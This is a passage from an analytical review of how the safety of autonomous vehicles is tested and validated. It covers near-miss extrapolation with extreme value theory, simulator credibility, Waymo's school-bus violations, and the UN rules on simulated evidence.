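Unlike these comparisons, *Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) used a real car. The researchers recreated two generated scenarios on a closed road and ran each 15 times with an automated vehicle. In 11 runs of the first scenario, the vehicle failed to react in time to a pedestrian who stepped out from behind an obstacle. In 9 runs of the second, it did not change course to avoid a scooter during a left turn. To keep the tests safe, the researchers had made the scenarios easier, for example by limiting the vehicle's speed.

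They call this definitive evidence that their scenarios reveal physical risks and not just simulator faults. That is fair for this vehicle in these two situations. The failure rates are imprecise, with 95 per cent intervals of 45 to 92 per cent for the pedestrian and 32 to 84 per cent for the scooter. Knowing how often an attentive human driver fails in these situations would help in judging whether they are reasonable tests.

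A track test can't show whether a simulator produces crashes as often as real traffic does. *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* compares the two rates at one roundabout. Simulated human traffic crashed $1.25\times10^{-4}$ times per kilometre, about 3 per cent more than the real rate of $1.21\times10^{-4}$. The paper also compares the types and severity of the simulated crashes with police reports from 2016 to 2020. This tests more than CrashSim's comparisons do, because a generator could match the mix of crashes perfectly without showing how often they happen. However, the results cover only human drivers at a single roundabout.

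### Forecasting crashes from near misses

Near misses are far more common than crashes, and statisticians can extrapolate from near misses to crashes. To do so, they need a measure of how close each encounter came to a crash, such as time to collision (TTC), which is the gap divided by the closing speed. The analyst records the lowest TTC in each encounter and might count anything under 1 second as a near miss.

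*Extreme value theory* is the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the chance of a flood higher than any on record. It deals with unusually large values, so the analyst reverses the sign and works with $Z = -\text{TTC}$. A near miss at 0.4 seconds becomes −0.4, and a crash happens when $Z$ reaches zero. Under fairly broad conditions, the amounts by which $Z$ exceeds a high threshold $u$ follow roughly the same family of curves, whatever the rest of the data look like. This gives

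$$P(\text{crash}) = r\left(1-\frac{k\,u}{s}\right)^{-1/k}$$

Here $r$ is the share of encounters that pass the threshold, the scale $s$ sets how far past the threshold they typically go, and the shape $k$ sets how quickly the tail thins out. The tail ends at a definite point if $k$ is negative, while a positive $k$ makes extreme values more common than under an exponential curve.

Suppose that one encounter in 1,000 falls below 1 second, so $r = 10^{-3}$ and $u = -1$, and that $s$ is 0.2 seconds. The bracket becomes $1+5k$, and the forecast depends heavily on $k$:

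| Shape, $k$ | Crash probability per encounter |
|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0 |
| −0.1 | $9.8\times10^{-7}$ |
| 0 (the exponential limit) | $6.7\times10^{-6}$ |
| 0.1 | $1.7\times10^{-5}$ |

Raising $k$ from −0.1 to 0.1 multiplies the forecast by almost 18. At $k = −0.2$, the tail ends exactly at the point of contact, so the formula implies that this car can never crash.

An analyst often can't tell from the data which of these rows applies. When $k$ is near zero, the standard error of its estimate is about $1/\sqrt{m}$ for $m$ near misses, or 0.1 for 100 near misses. The analyst also has to estimate $s$, and the errors in the two estimates partly offset each other. With both included, the standard large-sample formula gives a standard error of about $9/\sqrt{m}$ for the logarithm of the crash probability in this example. With 100 near misses and a true $k$ of zero, the 95 per cent interval would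 typically run from about $1.2\times10^{-6}$ to $3.9\times10^{-5}$.

Collecting those 100 near misses would take 100,000 encounters. Those encounters would most likely include no crashes, so extrapolating from near misses gives an early estimate of the crash rate, while counting crashes gives only an upper limit. With more data, the advantage of extrapolation is small, because counting crashes needs only about 1.8 times as many encounters to reach the same precision.

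Extrapolation reduces the number of encounters needed by a larger factor when a crash lies further beyond the near misses. If $s$ were 0.1 seconds, the crash probability would be $4.5\times10^{-8}$ and extrapolation would need about a thirteenth as many encounters as counting crashes. But it would still need about 19,000 near misses, from 19 million encounters, to reach a standard error of 30 per cent.

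All of this assumes that crashes are more extreme versions of the near misses. The undetected trailer, which caused subset simulation to fail, also violates this assumption because it leads to a crash without any near misses in the data beforehand. If such crashes happened in one encounter in 100,000, they would more than double the true crash probability in the first example, but the forecast would stay the same.

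Only a comparison with real crashes can test that assumption. Songchitruksa and Tarko (2006) made this comparison in *The extreme value theory approach to safety estimation*, for right-angle collisions at 12 intersections with traffic lights. They measured the time between one vehicle leaving the point of conflict and another reaching it, and forecast crashes from the shortest times. At seven of the 12 intersections, the forecast fell within the range that the crash record supported. We would expect more than seven if the forecasts were accurate, but the short observation period made them imprecise. The researchers calculated that three to six weeks of observation would match the precision of four years of crash counts.

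Those were human drivers at fixed locations, but Waymo's fleet has now had enough injury crashes for a similar test. A researcher with access to the fleet's near-miss data could use it to forecast the number of crashes of each type, then compare the forecasts with the recorded crashes. Front-to-rear crashes would be the best type to start with, since Waymo has had more of them than of any other.

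### Training on near misses

Near misses can also be used to train the car. *Dynamically Expanding Capacity of Autonomous Driving with Near-Miss Focused Training Framework* (2024) borrows an idea from education, that a learner may progress fastest with a slightly more capable partner. The method alternates between training a simulated attacker to produce near misses and training the car to evade the attacker. Severe collisions mark the limit of what the car can handle, so the attacker aims just short of that limit. As the car improves, the limit moves and the attacker has to improve too.

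Researchers at the University of Michigan and Tsinghua University have since trained driving software on both crashes and near misses. In University of Michigan Engineering's *Self-driving cars*, Henry Liu, who directs the Mcity test facility, describes a "seesaw problem" in which developers find a fault and train the software on variations of it, but then another side of the same problem appears, or a new one.

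Training on crashes alone could easily produce software that avoids those crashes but causes others. Suppose a million simulated encounters contain 10 crashes, all caused by braking too late. The simplest correction is to brake harder at everything, which prevents those 10 crashes but causes others when cars behind can't stop. Liu says near misses are about 1,000 times as common as crashes in simulated testing, so the same million encounters would contain about 10,000 cases in which the software narrowly avoided a crash. If the training includes them, a change that prevents the 10 crashes but turns hundreds of those near misses into crashes will score badly.

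Near misses also help with the noise that makes rare events hard to learn from. Dense reinforcement learning removes uneventful moments from the training data, but it doesn't make critical ones more common. If near misses count as critical, the share of critical examples rises about a thousandfold, and the rarity in Liu and Feng's theorem falls from, say, 6 to 3. This helps only if the software learns something about avoiding crashes from avoiding near misses.

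Liu and colleagues found that Autoware would not yield when it had the right of way at places such as roundabouts, which led to several crashes. If another driver enters too late, whether the result is a near miss or a crash depends on whether that driver brakes in time. Autoware makes the same mistake in both cases, so the near misses would reveal it sooner.

The ratio of 1,000 to 1 depends on what counts as a near miss. In the extreme-value example, encounters under 1 second were about 150 times as common as crashes. A looser threshold would give a higher ratio but would also include events that were never dangerous, such as slow manoeuvres close to a parked car.

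### The 90 per cent improvement

University of Michigan Engineering reports that the approach improved a vehicle's safety performance by 90 per cent at Mcity, and that the research appeared in *Nature Communications* in 2026. The announcement doesn't identify the article, the vehicle's software or the measure that improved. The article is probably the one named in *Software for "Breaking through safety performance stagnation in autonomous vehicles"* (2024), a deposit from the same university's traffic laboratory that contains code but no results.

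Without a stated measure, the figure could refer to the crash rate per mile in ordinary traffic, the share of deliberately dangerous tests that end in a crash, or a score that includes near misses. If the dangerous tests leave out common kinds of crash, the share that end in a crash could fall by 90 per cent while the crash rate in ordinary traffic barely changes.

Even a 90 per cent fall in the crash rate wouldn't necessarily make a system safe enough for the road. Such a fall from the Autoware rate that Liu and colleagues measured would leave about one crash every 3,300 miles, which by their comparison is still about 100 times the human rate. The precision of an estimated reduction depends on the number of crashes observed. If a vehicle crashed 20 times before training and twice afterwards over the same distance, the estimated reduction would be 90 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval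 from 59 to 99 per cent.

Training on near misses also makes them less useful for forecasting. Suppose the training halves the number of encounters under 1 second but does nothing about undetected trailers. If an analyst keeps the old values of $s$ and $k$, the forecast crash probability also halves, even if trailer crashes account for most of the risk. The analyst would have to refit the tail for the new software and check the fit against crashes that the training didn't target.

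### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo's trouble with school buses shows how hard it is to confirm a fix from a few incidents. American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop sign extended. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation after a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car driving around a stopped bus. By 20 November, the Austin school district had counted 19 illegal passes by Waymo cars since the start of the school year. Waymo updated its software that month and, in December, filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles that consisted of the same update. The district recorded more violations after the update.

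Although nineteen incidents are few for training a neural network, they are many examples of a single fault, and the law defines that fault clearly. The correct behaviour is also easy to demonstrate, because anyone with a bus and a closed road can stage stops repeatedly. But staged stops can't easily reproduce whatever confused the cars in traffic, such as a bus half hidden behind a lorry or one whose sign folds away as the car arrives.

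The first 19 violations occurred over about 13 weeks, or roughly 1.5 a week. If the cars kept meeting as many buses as before, two weeks without a violation would have been enough to show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate had fallen at all. The zero-failure bound implies that showing a 90 per cent reduction would take about 20 school weeks without a violation, more than half a school year. One violation in that time would raise the total needed to about 32 weeks.

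A safety standard would more naturally limit the share of stopped buses that the cars pass illegally, which can't be calculated from a count of violations alone. The 19 violations in Austin would be about one in 1,000 if Waymo's cars had met 20,000 stopped buses, but about one in 100 if they had met 2,000. To show a rate below one in 1,000, the company would need about 3,000 encounters without a violation, or about 4,700 with only one.

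Those encounters should come from ordinary service with the updated software, because the bound applies only to the mix of situations from which the encounters come. Three thousand staged stops with the same bus on the same road would reach the required number but would not support a bound for ordinary service. Because the district recorded violations after the November update, any count of encounters without a violation has to start again with the next version.

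## What a simulated failure rate says about the road

Suppose a developer reports that its system fails once in 10 million simulated miles, with a 90 per cent interval of plus or minus 30 per cent. The interval allows only for chance in which runs the simulator happened to produce. To claim the same rate for real roads, the developer needs four more premises:

1. The natural distribution is right in its tail, where the failures are.
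2. The simulator reproduces what the sensors detect and how other people react.
3. The system in the simulator behaves like the one in the cars.
4. The definition of failure covers the harms that matter.

A formula shows where the first two come in. Let $p(x)$ be how often scenario $x$ occurs and $r(x)$ the chance that it ends in failure. Then

$$\mu_{\text{road}}=\sum_x p_{\text{road}}(x)\,r_{\text{road}}(x),\qquad \mu_{\text{sim}}=\sum_x p_{\text{sim}}(x)\,r_{\text{sim}}(x)$$

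More simulation runs bring the estimate closer to $\mu_{\text{sim}}$ but don't reduce the gap between $\mu_{\text{sim}}$ and $\mu_{\text{road}}$. Feng and colleagues call their dense-learning estimates unbiased, by which they mean unbiased for $\mu_{\text{sim}}$.

### Errors in the natural distribution

Suppose every failure begins with another driver cutting in less than a second from a collision, and real drivers do this ten times as often as the model assumes. If the system handles each cut-in as well as it did in the simulator, it will fail ten times as often on the road, or once in a million miles instead of once in 10 million. The reported interval of 0.7 to 1.3 failures per 10 million miles therefore excludes the true rate, which is 10. Running a hundred times as many simulations would narrow the interval to between 0.97 and 1.03, but it would still be centered on 1.

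If these cut-ins cause only a share $s$ of the simulated failures, the true failure rate is $1+9s$ times the estimate, or 3.7 times when $s$ is 30 per cent. Errors in modelled frequencies multiply when a crash requires two rare conditions at once. If sharp cut-ins and wet roads are independent and each is three times as common as modelled, crashes that require both are nine times as common.

Even a large set of recordings provides little information about rare manoeuvres. Zhao and colleagues had 173,692 lane changes with a closing gap. If a dangerous manoeuvre appeared twice among them, the 95 per cent interval for its expected count would run from 0.24 to 7.2, a 30-fold range. A failure rate that depends on that manoeuvre is uncertain by the same factor, and the usual interval for a simulated test does not include this uncertainty.

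A tester who used importance sampling can check how much the estimated failure rate depends on the tail of the traffic model without running more simulations. Each failure has the weight $p(x)/q(x)$, so the tester can replace $p$ with another plausible model of traffic and recalculate the rate. If the rate changes tenfold between two models that fit the recordings equally well, the developer should record more of the manoeuvres responsible. This check only covers hazards that the simulator includes and that the proposal $q$ generated reasonably often.

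### Traffic models and crash records

Researchers can test a traffic model by simulating a road with only human drivers and comparing the crashes with police records. The Michigan group's learned model of a roundabout came within 3 per cent of the real crash rate, and its later simulation of Mcity, calibrated with data on real safety-critical events, was similarly close. These results are the best published support for the first premise, because a model has to get rare behaviour roughly right to produce crashes at the right rate. But most crash records couldn't confirm such close agreement, since even 100 recorded crashes would determine the real rate only to within about 20 per cent. A stricter test would be to tune a model at one junction and use it to predict the crash rate at another.

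A simulation can get the total crash rate right but the mix of crash types wrong, which can distort its estimate of an automated car's benefit. Suppose half the real crashes at a junction come from sharp cut-ins and half from failures to yield, but the model produces them in a ratio of 80 to 20. An automated car that prevented every failure-to-yield crash but no cut-in crashes would halve the real crash rate, while the simulation would predict a fall of only a fifth. The roundabout study reduced this risk by comparing crash types as well as the total.

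No such comparison can show how people behave around a driverless car. They may cut in more boldly if they have learned that it always brakes. This might partly explain why Waymo's front-to-rear injury crashes have fallen much less than its crashes at intersections, but the rates alone can't show whether it does.

### Simulated drivers who cause the crash

Many simulated crashes happen because the simulated traffic drives badly. In *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Li and colleagues collected results from studies that worked out who was to blame.

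| Test method | Crashes | Share not attributable to the system under test |
|---|---|---|
| Random starts, other vehicles at constant speed | 1,109 | 100% |
| AV-Fuzzer | 192 | 79% |
| DriveFuzz | 31 | 32% |
| Reinforcement learning | 256 to 290 | 6% to 37% |
| Carla Leaderboard, a public benchmark | 104 | 24% |

A tester makes a *false rejection* by failing a car for a crash it could not have avoided. Deleting these crashes would make the failure rate wrong, because crashes caused by other drivers still injure people. The tester needs to know whether real drivers make the same mistakes as often as the simulated ones do. Most of the methods in the table search for crashes instead of drawing traffic from a natural distribution, so the tester can't learn this from their crash counts.

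Failure counts can also mislead in other ways. The test generator DoppelTest produced 52 crashes in 330 scenarios, but only four were distinct. The other 48 differed only in objects that didn't affect the car's decision. The Carla Leaderboard combines failures into a score with no explanation of how the mix of easy, hard and impossible tests relates to real traffic.

The opposite error is *false acceptance*, in which a car passes by luck. Suppose two cars approach a merge at the same speed and collide only if both are within 5 metres of the merge point at once. A car that ignores the other still passes whenever the two cars' distances from that point differ by more than 10 metres.

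For this reason, Li and colleagues regard companies' published counts of incidents per mile as potentially superficial, and argue for judging a car by how many conflicts it met and how it handled them. The rate per mile is still the right measure of total harm on a given set of roads, because it includes the miles without conflicts. But counting conflicts makes it easier to apply a result to other roads. A car that fails in one conflict in 10,000 and meets a conflict every 1,000 miles fails once in 10 million miles. On busier streets with a conflict every 100 miles, the same car would fail once in a million miles.

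### Reactions, sensors and details that shouldn't matter

A simulator that leaves out apparently harmless traffic may give a different result from the road. LMDrive, an open-source driving system, merged successfully ahead of a car 35 metres from the merge point. When Li and colleagues added a second car 10 metres behind the first, LMDrive waited for both to pass, although the extra car should have made no difference.

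Sensors raise the same difficulty. In Song and colleagues' review of testing at a large car maker, practitioners reported that perception systems had partly or entirely missed pedestrians because of the colour of their clothing. A simulator can reproduce this failure only if it renders the clothing and background realistically. The lorry tests instead used position errors from a written specification, so a pedestrian blending into a hedge could not have affected the result. The practitioners also doubted that pixel-level changes designed to fool a camera system resemble anything a real camera would capture.

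### Pairing real runs with simulated copies

The best answer to doubts about a simulator is to run the same situations in both places and measure the difference. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, do this with control variates, the technique that earlier corrected an expensive simulation with cheaper ones:

1. Drive $n$ real scenes and record a measurement $F$ for each, such as the closest distance to another vehicle.
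2. Rebuild each scene in a simulator, run the same driving software and record the simulated measurement, $G$.
3. Simulate $k$ further scenes that have no real measurement, and record $G'$ for each.

The estimate is

$$\hat\mu=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(F_i-\beta G_i\right)+\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\beta G'_j$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the correction. Suppose the real runs average 10 metres, their simulated copies 9.5 and the extra simulations 8.5. The real sample seems to have been a metre roomier than usual, so with $\beta=1$ the estimate is $10-9.5+8.5$, or 9 metres. A simulator that overstates every distance by 2 metres does no harm, because the error appears in both simulated averages and cancels out. The method therefore needs a simulator whose results rise and fall with the real ones, even if they are consistently too high or too low.

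With the best choice of $\beta$, the variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu)=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(F)}{n}\left(1-\frac{k}{k+n}\,\rho^2\right)$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the real and simulated measurements. The factor before the bracket is the variance from the real runs alone. If $\rho$ is zero, simulation doesn't help at all.

Luo and colleagues tested this with 138 real drives through intersections and 781 extra simulations, using a simulator that rebuilt scenes from recordings of real drives. For the closest distance to another vehicle, the variance fell by 82.9 per cent. Even a perfect simulator would have reduced it by only 85 per cent, because $k/(k+n)$ is 0.85 for these numbers of runs. Matching the precision they achieved without simulation would have taken 807 real drives. On bends, with 75 real drives and 423 extra simulations, the variance fell by 69.5 per cent.

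The correlations were above 0.9, which is strong evidence that this simulator can reproduce a drive that has already happened. That is easier than predicting a new one. When the same software runs in a rebuilt scene, it tends to follow nearly the same path, and much of the distance to other cars then comes from the recording. The correlations are weaker evidence that the simulator can predict what other drivers would have done if the car had braked harder.

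A separate test on a public driving dataset suggests that such reactions matter a great deal. Luo and colleagues compared a simpler simulation, in which other road users followed fixed paths, with one in which they reacted. The two simulations' results for the share of intersection scenes with a time to collision under 1 second had a correlation of only about 0.43. The fixed-path simulation could therefore account for less than a fifth of the variation in near misses ($0.43^2 \approx 0.18$).

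They also tried the method on a four-legged robot, where the correlation between simulated and real errors was 0.07 and the variance fell by 0.3 per cent. They then trained a small network to predict the real error from the simulated one and the robot's commands, which raised the correlation to 0.62 and reduced the variance by about 6 per cent. The paper equates this reduction with 38 per cent more real tests, but that figure leaves out the 50 tests used to train the network. Going by the reported variances, about 6 per cent more real tests would have reduced the variance by the same amount.

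### Why pairing can't yet validate a crash rate

In principle, the same formula applies to crashes, with $F=1$ for a crash and 0 otherwise. Suppose the real car and its simulated copy each crash once in a million runs, but only half of each one's crashes occur in scenes where the other also crashes. The correlation is about 0.5 and its square is about 0.25. Unlimited simulation would reduce the real runs needed for a relative half-width of 30 per cent from 30 million to 22.5 million.

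A correlation of 0.995 would reduce the number of runs needed to about 300,000. But those runs would contain 0.3 failures on average, so the tester would have almost no way to check that the correlation was that high. In 138 runs without a real crash, every $F$ is zero and the correlation can't be calculated. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their method estimates averages and has not yet been extended to rare, severe outcomes. The method also assumes that the real drives are a random sample of ordinary driving, but developers often collect more of the interesting situations.

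Pairing is still useful for the steps that lead to a crash. A developer could compare how long the real and simulated perception systems lose track of a cyclist, or how hard each car brakes after the same cut-in. Large differences would be a good reason to reject the simulated crash rate. Close agreement would support it if real crashes develop through those same steps.

### Whether the tested system is the deployed one

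Even when a simulation runs the same software as the car, the software may behave differently than it would on the road. Li and colleagues examined whether eight open driving systems behave consistently when a test begins partway through a manoeuvre. Apollo needed 26 metres more to stop from 27.5 metres per second when the test started at that speed than when it was already braking from 30. For Autoware, the difference was 22 metres. Seven of the eight systems were inconsistent in braking, and all eight were inconsistent in acceleration.

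The driving system that comes with the Carla simulator crossed a junction safely when it started at 5 metres per second. When it was started 2.7 metres further along the same path, at the speed it had reached there in the first run, it accelerated less and hit the approaching car. A cut-in test that begins at the moment of the lane change could give a wrong result in the same way, because a real car arrives at that moment after minutes of driving. Starting each run several seconds earlier should reduce the problem, and a tester can check for it by varying the start and seeing whether the failure rate changes.

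Software updates are a more obvious threat to the premise. If a developer reruns 3,000 ordinary scenarios on the new version and each ends as it did on the old one, the zero-failure bound still allows as many as one scenario in 1,000 to end differently. That is a thousand times a failure probability of one in a million. Rerunning the old version's failures and near misses is far more efficient, but it can miss a new failure, so the developer has to search again even if the old estimate was excellent.

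### Harms that a collision count leaves out

A car can avoid collisions by not moving. In the lane-change tests by Li and colleagues, Autoware made no progress from any of its four starting states. Apollo was needlessly cautious in 12.7 per cent of its merging tests. A car that stops without reason can obstruct an ambulance or cause a crash behind it, but a test that counts only collisions would record these results as successes. It would also have recorded no failure when Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses without hitting anyone. Li and colleagues found that most test methods check no traffic rules or only simple ones, such as stopping at a red light.

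Multiplying a simulated rate of injury crashes by the human ratio of serious to injury crashes can also give a badly wrong estimate of serious crashes, as Waymo's record shows. Its human benchmark implies 58 serious crashes for every 1,024 injury crashes. At that ratio, Waymo's own 183 injury crashes should have included about ten serious ones. They included three, and a count that low would occur less than 1 per cent of the time if the human ratio applied. Here the method would have made the fleet look more dangerous than it was, but it would make a system look safer than it is if the system's remaining crashes happen mostly at high speed.

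A simulator can record the impact speed and angle of each crash and use them to estimate the chance of injury. The developer can then report separate rates for collisions, injuries, serious injuries and traffic violations. Each rate needs its own uncertainty interval, because a simulation with 30 crashes may contain only one or two severe ones.

### What a car maker's engineers can use

In the review by Song and colleagues, five practitioners rated 12 testing problems for importance and urgency. Making simulations credible scored 4.2 out of 5, behind only two questions about testing systems built as one neural network, which scored 4.4. Reusing safety evidence after an update scored 3.8. With five raters, a one-point change by one person would close the gap between 4.2 and 4.4, so the order means little. The high scores still suggest that practitioners regard the second premise as unsettled.

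The published research gives practitioners limited help with this. Of the 17 papers the review selected, 16 generate dangerous scenarios, and only one of those estimates a failure probability. The search covered only systems built as one neural network, so the proportion may differ for other systems. Practitioners preferred methods that learn from real traffic and asked for a common framework for comparing methods.

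The engineers' tools also limit what they can adopt. Many of the company's scenarios are recordings that engineers can't fully search or modify, and its infrastructure doesn't yet support the large-scale changes to scenarios that importance sampling over whole drives requires. The engineers also don't know what coverage to aim for or how a coverage figure would relate to safety.

### The UN rules on simulated evidence

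The June 2026 vote at the UN forum did not bring the new rules into force. According to a formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, countries in the 1958 agreement on vehicle standards have six months to object to draft Regulation No. 185. The regulation will take effect at the end of that period, in late January 2027, unless more than a fifth of them object. The Korea Herald puts the number of parties at 62, so 13 would have to object to block it. The parties that took part in the June vote supported it unanimously. UN News (2026) and WAM reported that the rules would take effect in about a month, but that is impossible under this agreement because of the six-month period.

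The United States, Canada and China don't belong to the 1958 agreement. They were among 13 countries that voted to add the same rules to a separate 1998 agreement, which doesn't require countries to accept one another's approvals.

The rules set a general standard that a system must match a competent human driver and be free from unreasonable risk, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, explains that the March draft of the 1998 version relies on safety assurance instead of explicit performance figures, and describes the audits involved. A manufacturer therefore can't get approval just by reporting one failure in so many million simulated miles. It has to run an audited safety management system and present a *safety case*, a structured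 argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe enough.

Simulation can be part of that evidence if the manufacturer shows that its tools are credible. A proposal listed in June by GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), an entry in an online index of vehicle regulations, would require manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of every simulation toolchain. The document for the lorry tests would have to state that the simulator included position errors but no undetected vehicles. Paired runs like those in *Sim2Val* could supply measurements for such a document.

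Without a numerical threshold, two authorities could judge the same evidence differently, and under the 1958 agreement a vehicle approved by the more lenient one can go on sale in the other countries without further checks. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), experts were preparing guidance on evidence and interpretation for a session in mid-September 2026, partly to make such judgements more uniform. But a developer could easily meet a fixed limit on the simulated failure rate without changing the car. Assuming that dangerous cut-ins were half as common, for example, would halve the reported rate. Li and colleagues propose a far stricter standard, around $10^{-8}$ failures per hour, and conclude that present test methods can't provide guarantees at that level.

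The rules also require manufacturers to monitor their vehicles after deployment, which allows a check on all four premises at once. Waymo already does something similar. It tests each version against acceptance criteria before release, then uses the road record to check whether the process worked. Suppose a simulation had predicted half of Waymo's actual rate of injury crashes. At 4 million miles a week, the company would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the error, with 95 per cent confidence, after about seven weeks. For serious crashes, the same check would take nearly eight years. A new manufacturer whose fleet drove 100,000 miles a week would need about five years even for injury crashes, assuming the same crash rates.
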